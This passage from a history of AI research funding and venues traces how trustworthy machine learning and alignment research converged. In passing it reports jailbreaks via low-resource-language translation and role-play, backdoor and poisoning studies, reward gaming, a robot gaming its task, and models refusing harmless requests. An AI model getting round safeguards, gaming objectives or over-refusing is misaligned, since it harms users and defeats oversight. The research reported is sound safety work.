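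DARPA's second program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), began in 2019. DARPA (2019) justified it with the example of an altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. The agency's budget request, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), calls defenses against such attacks essential for the military to rely on machine learning in contested environments. It lists $6.1 million for GARD in fiscal 2019 and $17.2 million for 2020.

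The chipmaker Intel led one four-year GARD team with Georgia Tech. According to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, a University of Maryland team received $3.1 million and wanted defenses that worked in practice and came with mathematical proofs. DARPA's *GARD* repeats a 2018 complaint by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that researchers often measured robustness in ways that might have little to do with security. DARPA therefore wanted tests based on realistic scenarios. GARD researchers released a public test platform, a toolbox of attacks and defenses, and pictures of physical patches designed to fool object detectors. By March 2024, DARPA was passing on technology from the program for military use, as Harper (2024) reported in *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

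NSF and Amazon expected to spend about $10 million each on fairness research over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). NSF (2021) argued that society would accept AI on a large scale only if it was trustworthy, and that this depended on being able to show that it was fair, transparent and accountable. Amazon had no part in choosing the projects.

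The program's rules favored technical research. A computer scientist had to lead each project, and every project had to "show computational innovation", though NSF encouraged teams to include social scientists. One suggested topic was proving that fairness criteria contradict one another, as Alexandra Chouldechova had done in 2017. The program paid for 21 projects in its first two years, according to Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*. NSF (2022) announced 13 more, including work on speech recognition, graduate admissions and risk scores in the juvenile justice system.

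### Robustness "as a means to improve AI safety"

Around 2021, Open Philanthropy began giving university researchers grants for work on adversarial examples. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that helped create it, describe six such grants in almost identical words. Each lasted three years and supported research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety".

| Researcher | University | Amount | Described by |
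|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Good Ventures |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |

Open Philanthropy's grants total about $3.4 million, or $1.1 million a year. DARPA requested about 15 times that annual amount for GARD in 2020, so Open Philanthropy was a fairly small funder of robustness research.

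The grant descriptions do not explain how robustness would improve safety, but a $2,351 contract offers more of a clue. Open Philanthropy used it to reimburse Steinhardt and three others for the computing costs of studying attacks that a model's developers had not foreseen. It expected this work to speed up progress on "adversarial, worst-case robustness". Christiano had argued in 2018 that powerful systems would need this kind of robustness.

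The people who handled the grants also knew both programs. Catherine Olsson, who investigated at least four of the six, had written "Unrestricted Adversarial Examples" with Christiano, Nicholas Carlini and others in 2018. Daniel Dewey, who worked with her on the grants to Mądry and Song, had helped run the 2015 competition. Open Philanthropy probably also wanted to attract more people to the subject. In *New roles on my team*, a member of its staff wrote that its technical safety team aimed to "build thriving fields" by funding good projects and research groups.

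These grants mostly paid established robustness researchers, and younger ones they had trained or worked with, to continue in the same field. Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras had all worked on the 2017 paper that built worst-case performance into the training objective, and Kolter had developed certified defenses.

Kolter later worked on a problem closer to alignment when he co-wrote a 2023 paper with Andy Zou and others on attacking chatbots. This was probably during his grant period, but many other robustness researchers also turned to chatbots that year, so the timing is weak evidence that the grant led him to this work.

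### A safety program without attackers

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures joined NSF in 2023 to fund research on "safe learning-enabled systems", meaning systems with parts that learn from data. The partners planned to spend $20 million over two years (NSF, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million contribution.

This program excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, although Open Philanthropy was already paying for work on adversarial examples. "Concrete Problems" made a similar division, covering accidents and leaving attacks to others. NSF may simply have wanted to avoid duplicating its program for secure and trustworthy computing, where it sent fairness applicants whose main subject was privacy.

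The call did include ideas from alignment research. One failure developers were meant to prevent was "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is very close to goal misgeneralization. According to the call, safety might also sometimes require reverse engineering a model to find behavior that ordinary testing would miss.

The funded projects were more conventional. In June 2024 (Cooper, 2024), NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. Most concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, often under unfamiliar conditions. Only two of the 11 project summaries dealt specifically with generative AI, and none described reverse engineering a model. One of those two projects, from Harvard, sought theoretical assurances that systems would not stray from their intended behavior in the near or long term.

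### Robustness in the newer programs

Open Philanthropy was still funding work on attacks in 2025, but had become more specific about which failures mattered. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 research areas in five groups, with adversarial machine learning first. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months, nearly 12 times the total of the six earlier grants. It argued that a system is unlikely to have a low risk of catastrophe unless one team repeatedly tries to break it while another fixes it.

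In its call, Open Philanthropy asked for inputs that make a model do something competent and goal-directed that its developers had clearly tried to prevent. This excluded failures caused by simple misunderstanding, like those in Redwood's injury project. Open Philanthropy especially wanted alternatives to adversarial training, because that method had not produced agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals. It also favored work that planted backdoors and tested whether alignment methods could remove them.

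Interpretability was also on the list, though Open Philanthropy noted that methods that use a model's internals had seldom outperformed those that don't. It wanted researchers to explore approaches beyond sparse autoencoders. The 21 areas did not include fairness, privacy or explanations for people affected by a model's decisions.

By then, even people who wanted more alignment research found it hard to separate from robustness research. One reader regretted how little of the call concerned building systems that do what their developers intend, in a comment on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, a forum post about the call. The reader thought the main exception was the search for alternatives to adversarial training.

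Coefficient Giving might not fund all the topics in the call now. It still hosts the detailed list, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), but warns that some of the material may be outdated.

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million international fund whose backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business and the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences invited proposals under the title "Science of Trustworthy AI", using "trustworthy" for much of what other funders call alignment. According to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), it wanted to understand, predict and control risks from the most advanced AI systems, and offered more than $5 million for some projects.

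In 2026, DARPA and NSF were also planning a joint program, AI Forge, for university projects on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. According to Granted AI (2026), a commercial site for grant applicants, a nonprofit would run it and the US standards agency NIST would be a third partner. If it goes ahead as described, two agencies that had funded trustworthy machine learning separately will jointly fund several subjects from alignment research.

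| Program | Stated purpose | Amount | Period | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute grants | Keep AI robust and beneficial | $6.5 million in the first round | From 2015, up to 3 years | 37 researchers and their teams |
| DARPA, GARD | Protect military AI from deception | $6.1 million for 2019; $17.2 million requested for 2020 | From 2019 | Universities and companies |
| NSF and Amazon, fairness | Make AI trustworthy and readily accepted | About $20 million planned | Awards in 2020–22 | 34 projects |
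| Open Philanthropy, robustness | Improve AI safety | $3.4 million | From about 2021, 3 years each | Six university researchers |
| NSF and Open Philanthropy, safe systems | Ensure safety under unfamiliar conditions | $20 million planned | 2023–24 | 11 projects announced in June 2024 |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | Reduce risks from misaligned AI | About $40 million planned | 2025 | Open to universities, nonprofits and individuals |
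| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Understand and control risks from advanced AI | Over $5 million for some projects | 2026, 1–3 years each | Open to researchers worldwide |

### New research or new descriptions?

Open Philanthropy's review of the 2015 grants is the most direct evidence that money changed what people studied. Open Philanthropy picked out nine promising projects that probably would not have happened without the competition. It thought eight other recipients might well have done similar work anyway. These eight belonged to the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members already worried about advanced AI.

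These are a funder's judgments about a competition it helped pay for, and its staff admitted that they had not studied the projects in depth. Comparing the recipients with the roughly 260 rejected applicants would provide better evidence. If most of the rejected applicants did the research they had proposed, the grants made little difference. The institute reported that its grants had led to 43 papers and that recipients had organized or attended 87 workshops, but these totals can include work that people would have done without the grants.

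GARD is stronger evidence that funding changed research practice. DARPA wanted shared tools for testing defenses, and the researchers it paid built and released them. But the University of Maryland team planned to build partly on its members' earlier research, so even GARD partly funded the continuation of existing work.

Researchers have described the same work differently for different audiences. In a post about the 2021 safety agenda, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that they wrote the agenda for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). The post, written for a different audience, presented many of the same research areas as ways to reduce that risk.

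Grant applications create a similar incentive. Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to its concerns about misaligned AI. The other generative AI project in NSF's 2024 list, from UCLA and the University of Illinois, was about checking that AI-generated sequences meet safety constraints. According to its summary, the project would reduce unexpected failures, prevent discrimination, align systems with human values and build public trust. It may contribute to all of these, but the same summary could have appealed to almost any funder in the table. Money may also have encouraged some language researchers to adopt the label "mechanistic".

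### From universities to AI companies

Some of the clearest changes in researchers' work came when they changed employers. Mądry took leave from MIT in 2023 to lead OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a paper he co-wrote under OpenAI's safety research, although its topic is how training data influence models of different sizes. Kolter stayed at Carnegie Mellon when he joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and he chairs the board's safety committee.

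Carlini, who had broken many published defenses, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025. That year he also co-authored a study of how few poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. Olsson had already moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, where she led a 2022 paper on induction heads. Within a few years, she had worked on adversarial examples, grants for robustness and mechanistic interpretability. Tom Brown, first author of "Unrestricted Adversarial Examples", led the GPT-3 paper at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. His move was at least partly toward making models more capable.

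None of this shows that the grants caused the moves. Carlini and Brown were not among Open Philanthropy's six recipients, and AI companies had their own reasons to hire people who knew how models fail. The companies also do robustness research. The same 2025 review lists a paper under OpenAI on whether models are harder to attack when they have more computing time to answer, and describes jailbreak robustness as part of Google DeepMind's safety work.

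## Where was the research presented and published?

Fairness and security researchers began with small workshops at machine learning conferences and later founded their own conferences. Alignment researchers also ran workshops, some jointly with trustworthy machine learning researchers, but published much of their work as preprints and forum posts. Peer-reviewed venues devoted to alignment are very recent.

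Conferences matter more in computer science than in most other sciences. Reviewers choose the papers, and a paper in the proceedings helps a researcher's career much as a journal article does in other fields. A workshop is a smaller meeting that researchers organize alongside a conference, usually with lighter review and often without formal proceedings.

### From workshops to conferences

Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organized the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) on December 12, 2014, according to NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. NeurIPS, then called NIPS, is one of the largest machine learning conferences. They were responding to the White House, which had warned in a review of "big data" that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended it, and had asked for more technical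 experts to work on the problem.

In the call that NeurIPS published, the organizers asked how a classifier could be accurate without discriminating, which formal definitions of fairness were meaningful, and whether a classifier would stay accurate once the public knew what it relied on. In the blog post *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), mathbabe, who attended, wrote that the organizers had brought together people from law, computer science and policy. The blogger had left a job in 2011 to study such questions and knew of nobody else working on them then.

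The FAT/ML workshop held its fifth edition in Stockholm in July 2018 and described its audience as "a growing community of researchers, practitioners, and policymakers" (FAT/ML, 2018). By then fairness researchers also had a full conference, FAT*, which later became FAccT. Its sister conference AIES, on AI, ethics and society, also began in 2018. By July 2025 FAccT had published 937 papers and AIES 833, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026).

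Security researchers took longer to found a conference. *Related Workshops*, a list by the organizers of BANDS, a 2023 workshop on backdoors, includes eight earlier workshops at five conferences, starting with "Machine Learning and Computer Security" at NeurIPS in 2017. Later workshop titles included the phrases "Trustworthy ML" in 2020 and "Security and Safety" in 2021. The field got its own conference in 2023, SaTML, short for secure and trustworthy machine learning.

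Explainability researchers met at workshops on human interpretability at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) from 2016. They could also submit to the fairness conference, ACM FAT*, whose 2019 call for papers listed interpretable models, audits and explanations of algorithms' outputs under transparency. Fairness and explainability research therefore shared a venue early on, while most work on attacks appeared elsewhere.

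### Where the two programs met

In June 2016 six researchers held the workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at ICML in New York. Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI, and the other four, including Jacob Steinhardt, Percy Liang and Thomas Dietterich, were at universities. In *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) asked for papers on robustness, adaptation and monitoring, especially where a system meets very unfamiliar inputs or where failure would have serious consequences. One question was what an agent should do in a radically new situation when it is unsure what it should minimize.

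The call referred to keeping AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run", close to the wording of the 2015 open letter, but did not mention superintelligence. The workshop thus took much the same approach as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which came out the same month. Robustness and monitoring were also two of the four headings in the 2021 safety agenda, which Steinhardt co-wrote.

The organizers repeated the workshop at NeurIPS that December with a partly different team, which included Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Duvenaud. According to NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, they now also asked how to build systems safely "on a scale where human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible". One sponsor was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, whose own *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* counts 29 papers. CSER said it supported such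 workshops to embed safety in the wider field and to provide somewhere to publish. The Future of Life Institute reported from the conference that a symposium on law and a workshop on interpretability had dealt with near-term issues, while this workshop had also covered long-term ones. ICML hosted another edition, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, in 2017.

The best record of who attended comes from a 2019 workshop at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Its organizers wanted to bring near-term and long-term safety researchers together, according to *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019). They divided safety into three areas that mixed the two programs' subjects. Specification covered reward hacking and side effects but also fairness. Robustness covered safe exploration as well as worst-case performance. Assurance covered interpretability, privacy and whether people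 can interrupt a system.

The invited talks fitted this plan, with Hadfield-Menell speaking on value alignment, Cynthia Rudin on interpretability and Ian Goodfellow on adversarial examples. Goodfellow urged the audience to study attackers who do more than make small changes to an input, as he and Justin Gilmer had argued the year before.

Of the 35 papers that the organizers accepted, 14 were about adversarial examples and only five about long-term safety or value alignment. Another five were about interpretability, two about fairness and one about privacy. Krakovna explained that so many accepted papers were about adversarial examples because half of the near-term submissions were. The organizers could choose the headings and speakers, but the mix of papers depended mostly on how many people were working on each subject.

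Some of the five alignment papers built on the older program's ideas. David Krueger and colleagues started from distribution shift and asked what happens if the system causes the shift itself. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could make the job easier by waking the owner early every morning. Another paper tested whether agents trained in a few simple environments would avoid catastrophes in new ones, and found that combining several models helped.

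Panelists at the workshop thought interpretability would help with every safety problem. They also compared reward gaming to a search for adversarial examples, two years before that comparison appeared in the 2021 agenda. But one warning was that similar problems may not have similar solutions, since a fix for today's systems might be too narrow to help with value alignment.

### Existential risk in the call for papers

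By 2022 some organizers no longer thought they had to leave existential risk out. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), an announcement on the forum LessWrong, describes what its writers believed was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. The workshop's four topics were those of the 2021 agenda. The organizers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for researchers who explained well how their work related to existential risk. These explanations had to engage with existing arguments about the risk or about ways to reduce it.

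The prize money gave robustness researchers a reason to read the alignment literature, but also a reason to add a few paragraphs to work they had already done. The prize rules alone can't show which happened more often. Fairness was not among the four topics. Researchers could present work on discrimination at a separate workshop at the same conference, on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning, which listed its concerns as security, privacy, fairness, transparency and ethics (TSRML, 2022). Both workshops had room for papers on adversarial attacks, so they differed mainly in their coverage of fairness and existential risk.

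A workshop at NeurIPS the following year covered these subjects together again. According to NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023), the organizers, including Krueger from the 2019 workshop, wanted to promote "fairness, equity, accountability, transparency, and safety" in work on language models. Speakers included the AI ethics researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Andy Zou, who spoke about universal jailbreaks.

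The best paper combined the two programs' concerns. Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, and GPT-4 gave usable help 79 percent of the time because its safety training treated languages unequally. They argued that this neglect had previously hurt mostly the people who speak those languages, but now endangered everyone, because anyone can use a free translation service.

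Two other papers connected the fields in less obvious ways. One proposed choosing a chatbot's instructions by putting statistical limits on its worst responses and on differences in quality between groups of users. Another studied unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data from a model, and found that a popular method could make the model less fair. Many papers belonged to only one field, such as those presenting a dataset of subtly misogynistic text and a jailbreak that gets a model to play a character. Still, the fields overlapped more here than in the 2019 papers, probably because both groups of researchers were now studying the same chatbots.

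The SoLaR organizers reviewed papers for the 2025 edition in two tracks with separate reviewers. They divided the tracks by method, so work on bias and work on alignment both went into the machine learning track, while philosophy, policy and studies of people went into the other. In the call for papers (SoLaR, 2025), the examples of work on transparency and interpretability included three papers that seldom appear on the same reading list: Anthropic's paper on induction heads, Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanation and the original paper on model cards.

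The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has held a conference since 2025 and was publishing the second volume of its proceedings by July 2026. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* appeared in that volume and describes the association's members as working where safety, ethics and alignment meet.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for groups that attend the same meetings but don't engage with each other's ideas, for instance in parallel sessions or in projects where one side handles fairness and the other alignment. They warn that this can lead researchers to rediscover ideas the other group already has. The 2019 workshop had some of these features, though its panels discussed the overlaps directly.

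### Six years of one workshop

In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) sorted by subject all 144 papers in the proceedings of TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language processing that has met alongside conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics since 2021. Counting a workshop's papers over several years is a better guide to what researchers present than the organizers' stated aims. A paper could have more than one subject or none, so the columns do not add up to the totals.

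| Subject | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Fairness and bias | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Robustness and attacks | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 |
| Ethics and safety | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All papers | 8 | 8 | 28 | 21 | 38 | 41 |

The workshop changed most with its 2023 edition, the first after the release of ChatGPT. It more than tripled in size, and robustness and truthfulness appeared as topics for the first time. Early papers were mostly about why a classifier made a decision or whether it was biased, while later ones were about whether a chatbot makes things up and whether users can get around its refusals.

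Fairness has had six or seven papers a year at the workshop since 2023, so by number of papers it is the most stable subject, as Gupta and colleagues say. But the workshop kept growing, and fairness's share of the papers fell from 31 percent in the first two years to 15 percent in 2026. Robustness has made up about a fifth of the papers every year since 2023.

Explainability accounted for more than half of the papers in the first two years, 5 percent in 2025 and 32 percent in 2026. Gupta and colleagues attribute the recent increase to mechanistic interpretability, and several of the 2026 papers use its tools, such as sparse autoencoders and linear probes. One found that probes that seemed to detect a model's type of reasoning were detecting the format of the task, the kind of mistake language researchers had warned about years earlier. However, the 13 explainability papers from 2026 also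 include a set of Korean legal questions and a comparison of models' explanations of their own answers with people's reasons, so mechanistic work does not account for all of the increase.

To sort the papers, one researcher read each title and abstract and marked the paper's main subjects. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0, did this too, using the same instructions. All three agreed completely on 87 of the 144 papers. The researcher then reviewed the rest and made the final decision.

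Agreement between the researcher and the two models was 0.89 and 0.78 for fairness but only 0.53 and 0.51 for ethics and safety, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The low agreement on ethics and safety matters because that category includes alignment, while attacks fall under robustness. One 2026 paper proved that a model can pass every test of its outputs and still become badly misaligned after a single harmless-looking training step. Gupta and colleagues discuss it as safety research, but its final label was robustness alone. The same happened with a paper on why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. The count of nine safety papers in 2026 therefore depends heavily on how one person separated safety from robustness, a boundary that researchers in the two programs have never agreed on.

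The study also has smaller problems. Its text sometimes gives 11 explainability papers and eight safety papers for 2026 instead of 13 and nine, though the increase is large either way. The first two editions together had only 16 papers, so one or two more would have changed the percentages noticeably. Several of the researchers had also helped edit the proceedings they were studying.

TrustNLP is also just one workshop. To see whether it was typical, Gupta and colleagues collected 2,169 papers with words such as "bias", "jailbreak" or "alignment" in their titles from four large language-processing conferences, and had Claude Sonnet 5 label them. The mix of subjects was similar to TrustNLP's, which suggests that the trends were not limited to the workshop. But the comparison provides little evidence about FAccT, AIES or the general machine learning conferences, and none about forums. It also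 can't show whether alignment researchers had joined the workshop or its regulars had taken up alignment.

### Why so much alignment work appeared on forums

The people who built the Alignment Forum, an online forum for alignment research, thought that two decades earlier they might have founded a conference or journal. They chose a forum because they expected it to provide faster, more thorough review and help scattered researchers with very different approaches set common standards.

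Alignment researchers had few good alternatives. When the founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for the field, announced their plans, they wrote that traditional journals are slow and that their reviewers often don't know the alignment literature. They also wrote that machine learning conferences have rushed reviewers, favor short-term gains in performance and often have no place for work outside ordinary computer science. The lack of a place for such work would have been a serious obstacle for MIRI's early research on decision theory, for example. Some researchers also avoided journals and conferences because they feared speeding up dangerous progress.

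Researchers can publish quickly on forums and share work that conferences tend to reject, such as half-finished ideas and admissions of failure. A journal would probably have taken longer to publish Daniel Ziegler's doubts about Redwood's injury classifier, and might have rejected them. Posts could also reach academic readers, as Paul Christiano's 2018 post on worst-case guarantees did.

The main drawback was uneven review. According to the Alignment Journal, a few posts get deep scrutiny, but expert review is often missing for all but the most popular work, and universities give reviewers no credit for it. Forum posts and workshop papers also do less for an academic career, and people who explain AI risk to the public prefer to cite peer-reviewed research. The journal's founders had a reason to stress these faults because they were making a case for their own publication, but critics of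 the field make a similar complaint. The organizers of a 2026 workshop in Copenhagen on "critical AI safety" cited the habit of publishing in forums as a sign that the field lacks basic standards (PhilEvents' *CFP* (2026)).

Work posted on forums was also easy to miss, as the quarrel over rediscovery in interpretability showed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had the same problem when they compared AI ethics with AI safety. They could download the complete proceedings of two conferences for ethics, but for safety they had to start from an earlier collection of 383 papers and add 1,397 more, mostly from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They left out blog posts because these usually lack the abstracts and other standard information their methods needed. Counts of safety research therefore tend to omit some of the writing that safety researchers read most.

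Researchers also exchanged ideas at meetings built around talks. Eighty leading machine learning researchers attended the first Alignment Workshop in San Francisco in February 2023, and the second took place in New Orleans just before NeurIPS that December, according to FAR.AI's *Past Events*. The series had reached Seoul by July 2026 (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026)). Such meetings can introduce conference researchers to alignment, but they produce much less that outsiders can read or cite.

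### Does alignment have a peer-reviewed venue now?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose data ended in July 2025, wrote that no peer-reviewed conference was devoted exclusively to AI safety. The claim depended on the words "conference" and "exclusively", because safety researchers had peer-reviewed workshops. Two or three reviewers read each paper submitted to AISafety (2022), a workshop at a general AI conference, and the organizers published the proceedings. A similar workshop that year, listed in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* (2022), opened with a session on bias and fairness, so it was not exclusively about safety in the narrow sense.

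ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on alignment, has reviewed proceedings, so the claim no longer quite holds. Its organizers offered reviewers $200 for a useful report, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for summarizing the review in public, for a total of about $850 per paper. The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies. ODYSSEY belongs to a series with a strong emphasis on mathematical theory, so it is not a general conference for safety research in the way that FAccT is for fairness.

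Alignment researchers can also now publish at a large general conference. For its January 2026 meeting, AAAI (2025) invited papers to a special track on AI alignment, which Hadfield-Menell chaired with two colleagues. The track covered the control of superintelligence, robustness to attackers, explanations for different kinds of people, and ways for affected communities to help choose an AI system's values. Alignment researchers had mostly left that last subject to fairness researchers. A table of contents from Curran Associates for an AAAI alignment track lists a paper on explainable image recognition near one on the trade-offs of training chatbots on many people's values. This track is probably the broadest peer-reviewed venue that alignment research has had.

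The Alignment Journal has a much narrower scope. It began inviting selected papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone that October. Its first-year funding came from a philanthropic fund for AI safety. Christiano is an adviser, and the senior editors include Hadfield-Menell and Vanessa Kosoy, who both presented work at the 2019 workshop. The founders expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and to publish a reviewer's assessment with every paper they accept.

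The journal's editors want papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. They intend to reject attacks and defenses that don't engage with theory, and interpretability papers that only report what someone found inside a model. That would exclude much of the work on jailbreaks and sparse autoencoders that has brought the two programs closer together. They also say they are unlikely for now to review papers on ethics, governance or AI's effects on society, though they especially welcome social choice theory. The journal could therefore publish a proof about how RLHF combines raters' preferences, but probably not a study of whether the people affected by those preferences can appeal.

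## How separate are the two communities today?

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics still write most of their papers with people from their own side. But the size of the gap depends heavily on which papers count as safety, and the main study of co-authorship splits trustworthy machine learning between the two sides. The two sides overlap more in what they study. Both now work on robustness, explanations and jailbreaks, though safety researchers have taken up little of the work on fairness.

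### Who writes with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which they circulated in December 2025 and published in July 2026. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Nine of the conferences covered machine learning or language processing in general, and the others were FAccT, AIES and SaTML. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

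Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to classify each paper as safety if it matched only safety keywords, ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. Just under 10 percent were mixed, and the rest were split almost evenly between safety and ethics. The researchers scored each author the same way across all of that author's papers, and limited the network to the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

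The main measure was homophily, the share of links that join people in the same group. Suppose A, B and C work on safety, and D, E and F work on ethics. Each person has co-written papers with the other two in their group, which makes six links, and C has also co-written one with D. Six of the seven links stay within a group, so homophily is 86 percent. For the safety group alone it is 75 percent, because three of the four links involving a safety researcher stay within the group.

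In Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network, 83.1 percent of links connected researchers in the same field. The share was 73.5 percent for links involving safety researchers and 68.2 percent for links involving ethics researchers. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 51 percent of all links would have stayed within a field. Roytburg and Miller also ran two random tests, one shuffling the field labels and the other rewiring the links, and both produced a lower share of same-field links than the real network.

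### Half the authors were mixed

By Roytburg and Miller's own definitions, an author who works only on safety and one who works only on ethics can never share a paper, so these links can't join authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", as they say. In the example, the paper by C and D must count as safety, ethics or mixed. If it counts as safety, D becomes a mixed author. If it counts as ethics, C does, and if it is mixed, both do.

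But the three published percentages fit together exactly if there were only two groups and about 17 percent of links crossed between them. Roytburg and Miller classed 51 percent of the authors in the network as mixed, so they seem to have assigned these authors to one side before counting links, probably the side that matched more of their keywords. The 83 percent would then be the share of links between authors who lean the same way, about half of whom used both sides' vocabulary.

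The method itself creates some homophily, because an author's label depends partly on the paper that made the link. In a hypothetical group with no preference for either field, each researcher writes two papers. A coin toss decides the subject of each paper, and another toss assigns a side to anyone with one paper in each field. Two co-authors who share one of their papers would then be on the same side 62.5 percent of the time instead of 50. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, so some of the difference between 51 and 83 percent comes from the method, though a real preference for one's own side probably accounts for much of it.

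A second network, which linked papers that shared an author, suggests that individuals cross over fairly often. Only 46.5 percent of the links involving a safety paper led to another safety paper, which implies that the rest led to ethics papers. By chance alone, though, only about 25 percent of the links would have stayed within safety.

### Bridges and distances

According to the abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two sides. The results table gives this figure for authors instead. The best-connected 5 percent of authors appeared on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers.

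But with the labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few people with many co-authors hold the whole network together, whatever they work on, so this is weak evidence that bridges between safety and ethics are unusually scarce. The evidence for a warning that the connections are fragile is weak for the same reason. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains that ran through the top 1 percent fell from 58 percent to zero, but it fell to zero in the shuffled network too.

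Chain lengths are better evidence. Of all pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent had a chain of five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. But according to a table in the preprint of *Mind the Gap!*, only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers had a chain that short, compared with 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers, so a typical ethics researcher was slightly closer to people in safety than to other people in ethics. At seven steps, pairs from different sides were not significantly harder to connect than pairs from the same side.

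### A line through trustworthy machine learning

The choice of keywords matters more for the history of trustworthy machine learning and alignment than any of these percentages. The preprint's safety list includes "AI robustness", "distributional shift", "interpretability" and "explainability" alongside "reward hacking" and "existential risk". The ethics list includes "group fairness", "data privacy" and "trustworthy AI". A new paper on adversarial training or LIME would therefore count as safety and one on equalized odds as ethics, although all three topics belong to trustworthy machine learning. A paper on whether robust classifiers are also fair would count as mixed even if it had nothing to do with alignment.

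The study therefore groups alignment with half of trustworthy machine learning and compares them with the other half and AI ethics. It can't show how close alignment researchers are to robustness researchers, because it puts them in the same group. If Nicholas Carlini writes a paper with an alignment researcher, for example, it would normally count as a link within safety. Robustness is also the subject that the two programs have exchanged most, so the study misses much of the exchange between them. It is better evidence of how far fairness and privacy researchers are from alignment and robustness researchers.

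Some keywords are also very broad. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that mentions validating a survey might be classified as mixed. Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 hand-sorted papers. The safety list caught 91 percent of safety papers but also matched 41 percent of papers that should not have counted. The ethics list caught 80 percent of ethics papers and wrongly matched 56 percent of others. The language model later removed most of the irrelevant papers. It was also instructed to assign each remaining paper to a side, but the study still used the keywords to decide this.

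Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because these had not been peer reviewed and partly to avoid counting papers twice. They also left out forum posts, and the 2025 NeurIPS and ICML papers were not yet available. These omissions exclude a lot of alignment research, but their effect on the measured gap between the two communities is hard to guess. Someone who only posts on forums may have no contact with ethics researchers, while long papers from AI companies can bring together researchers from many specialties.

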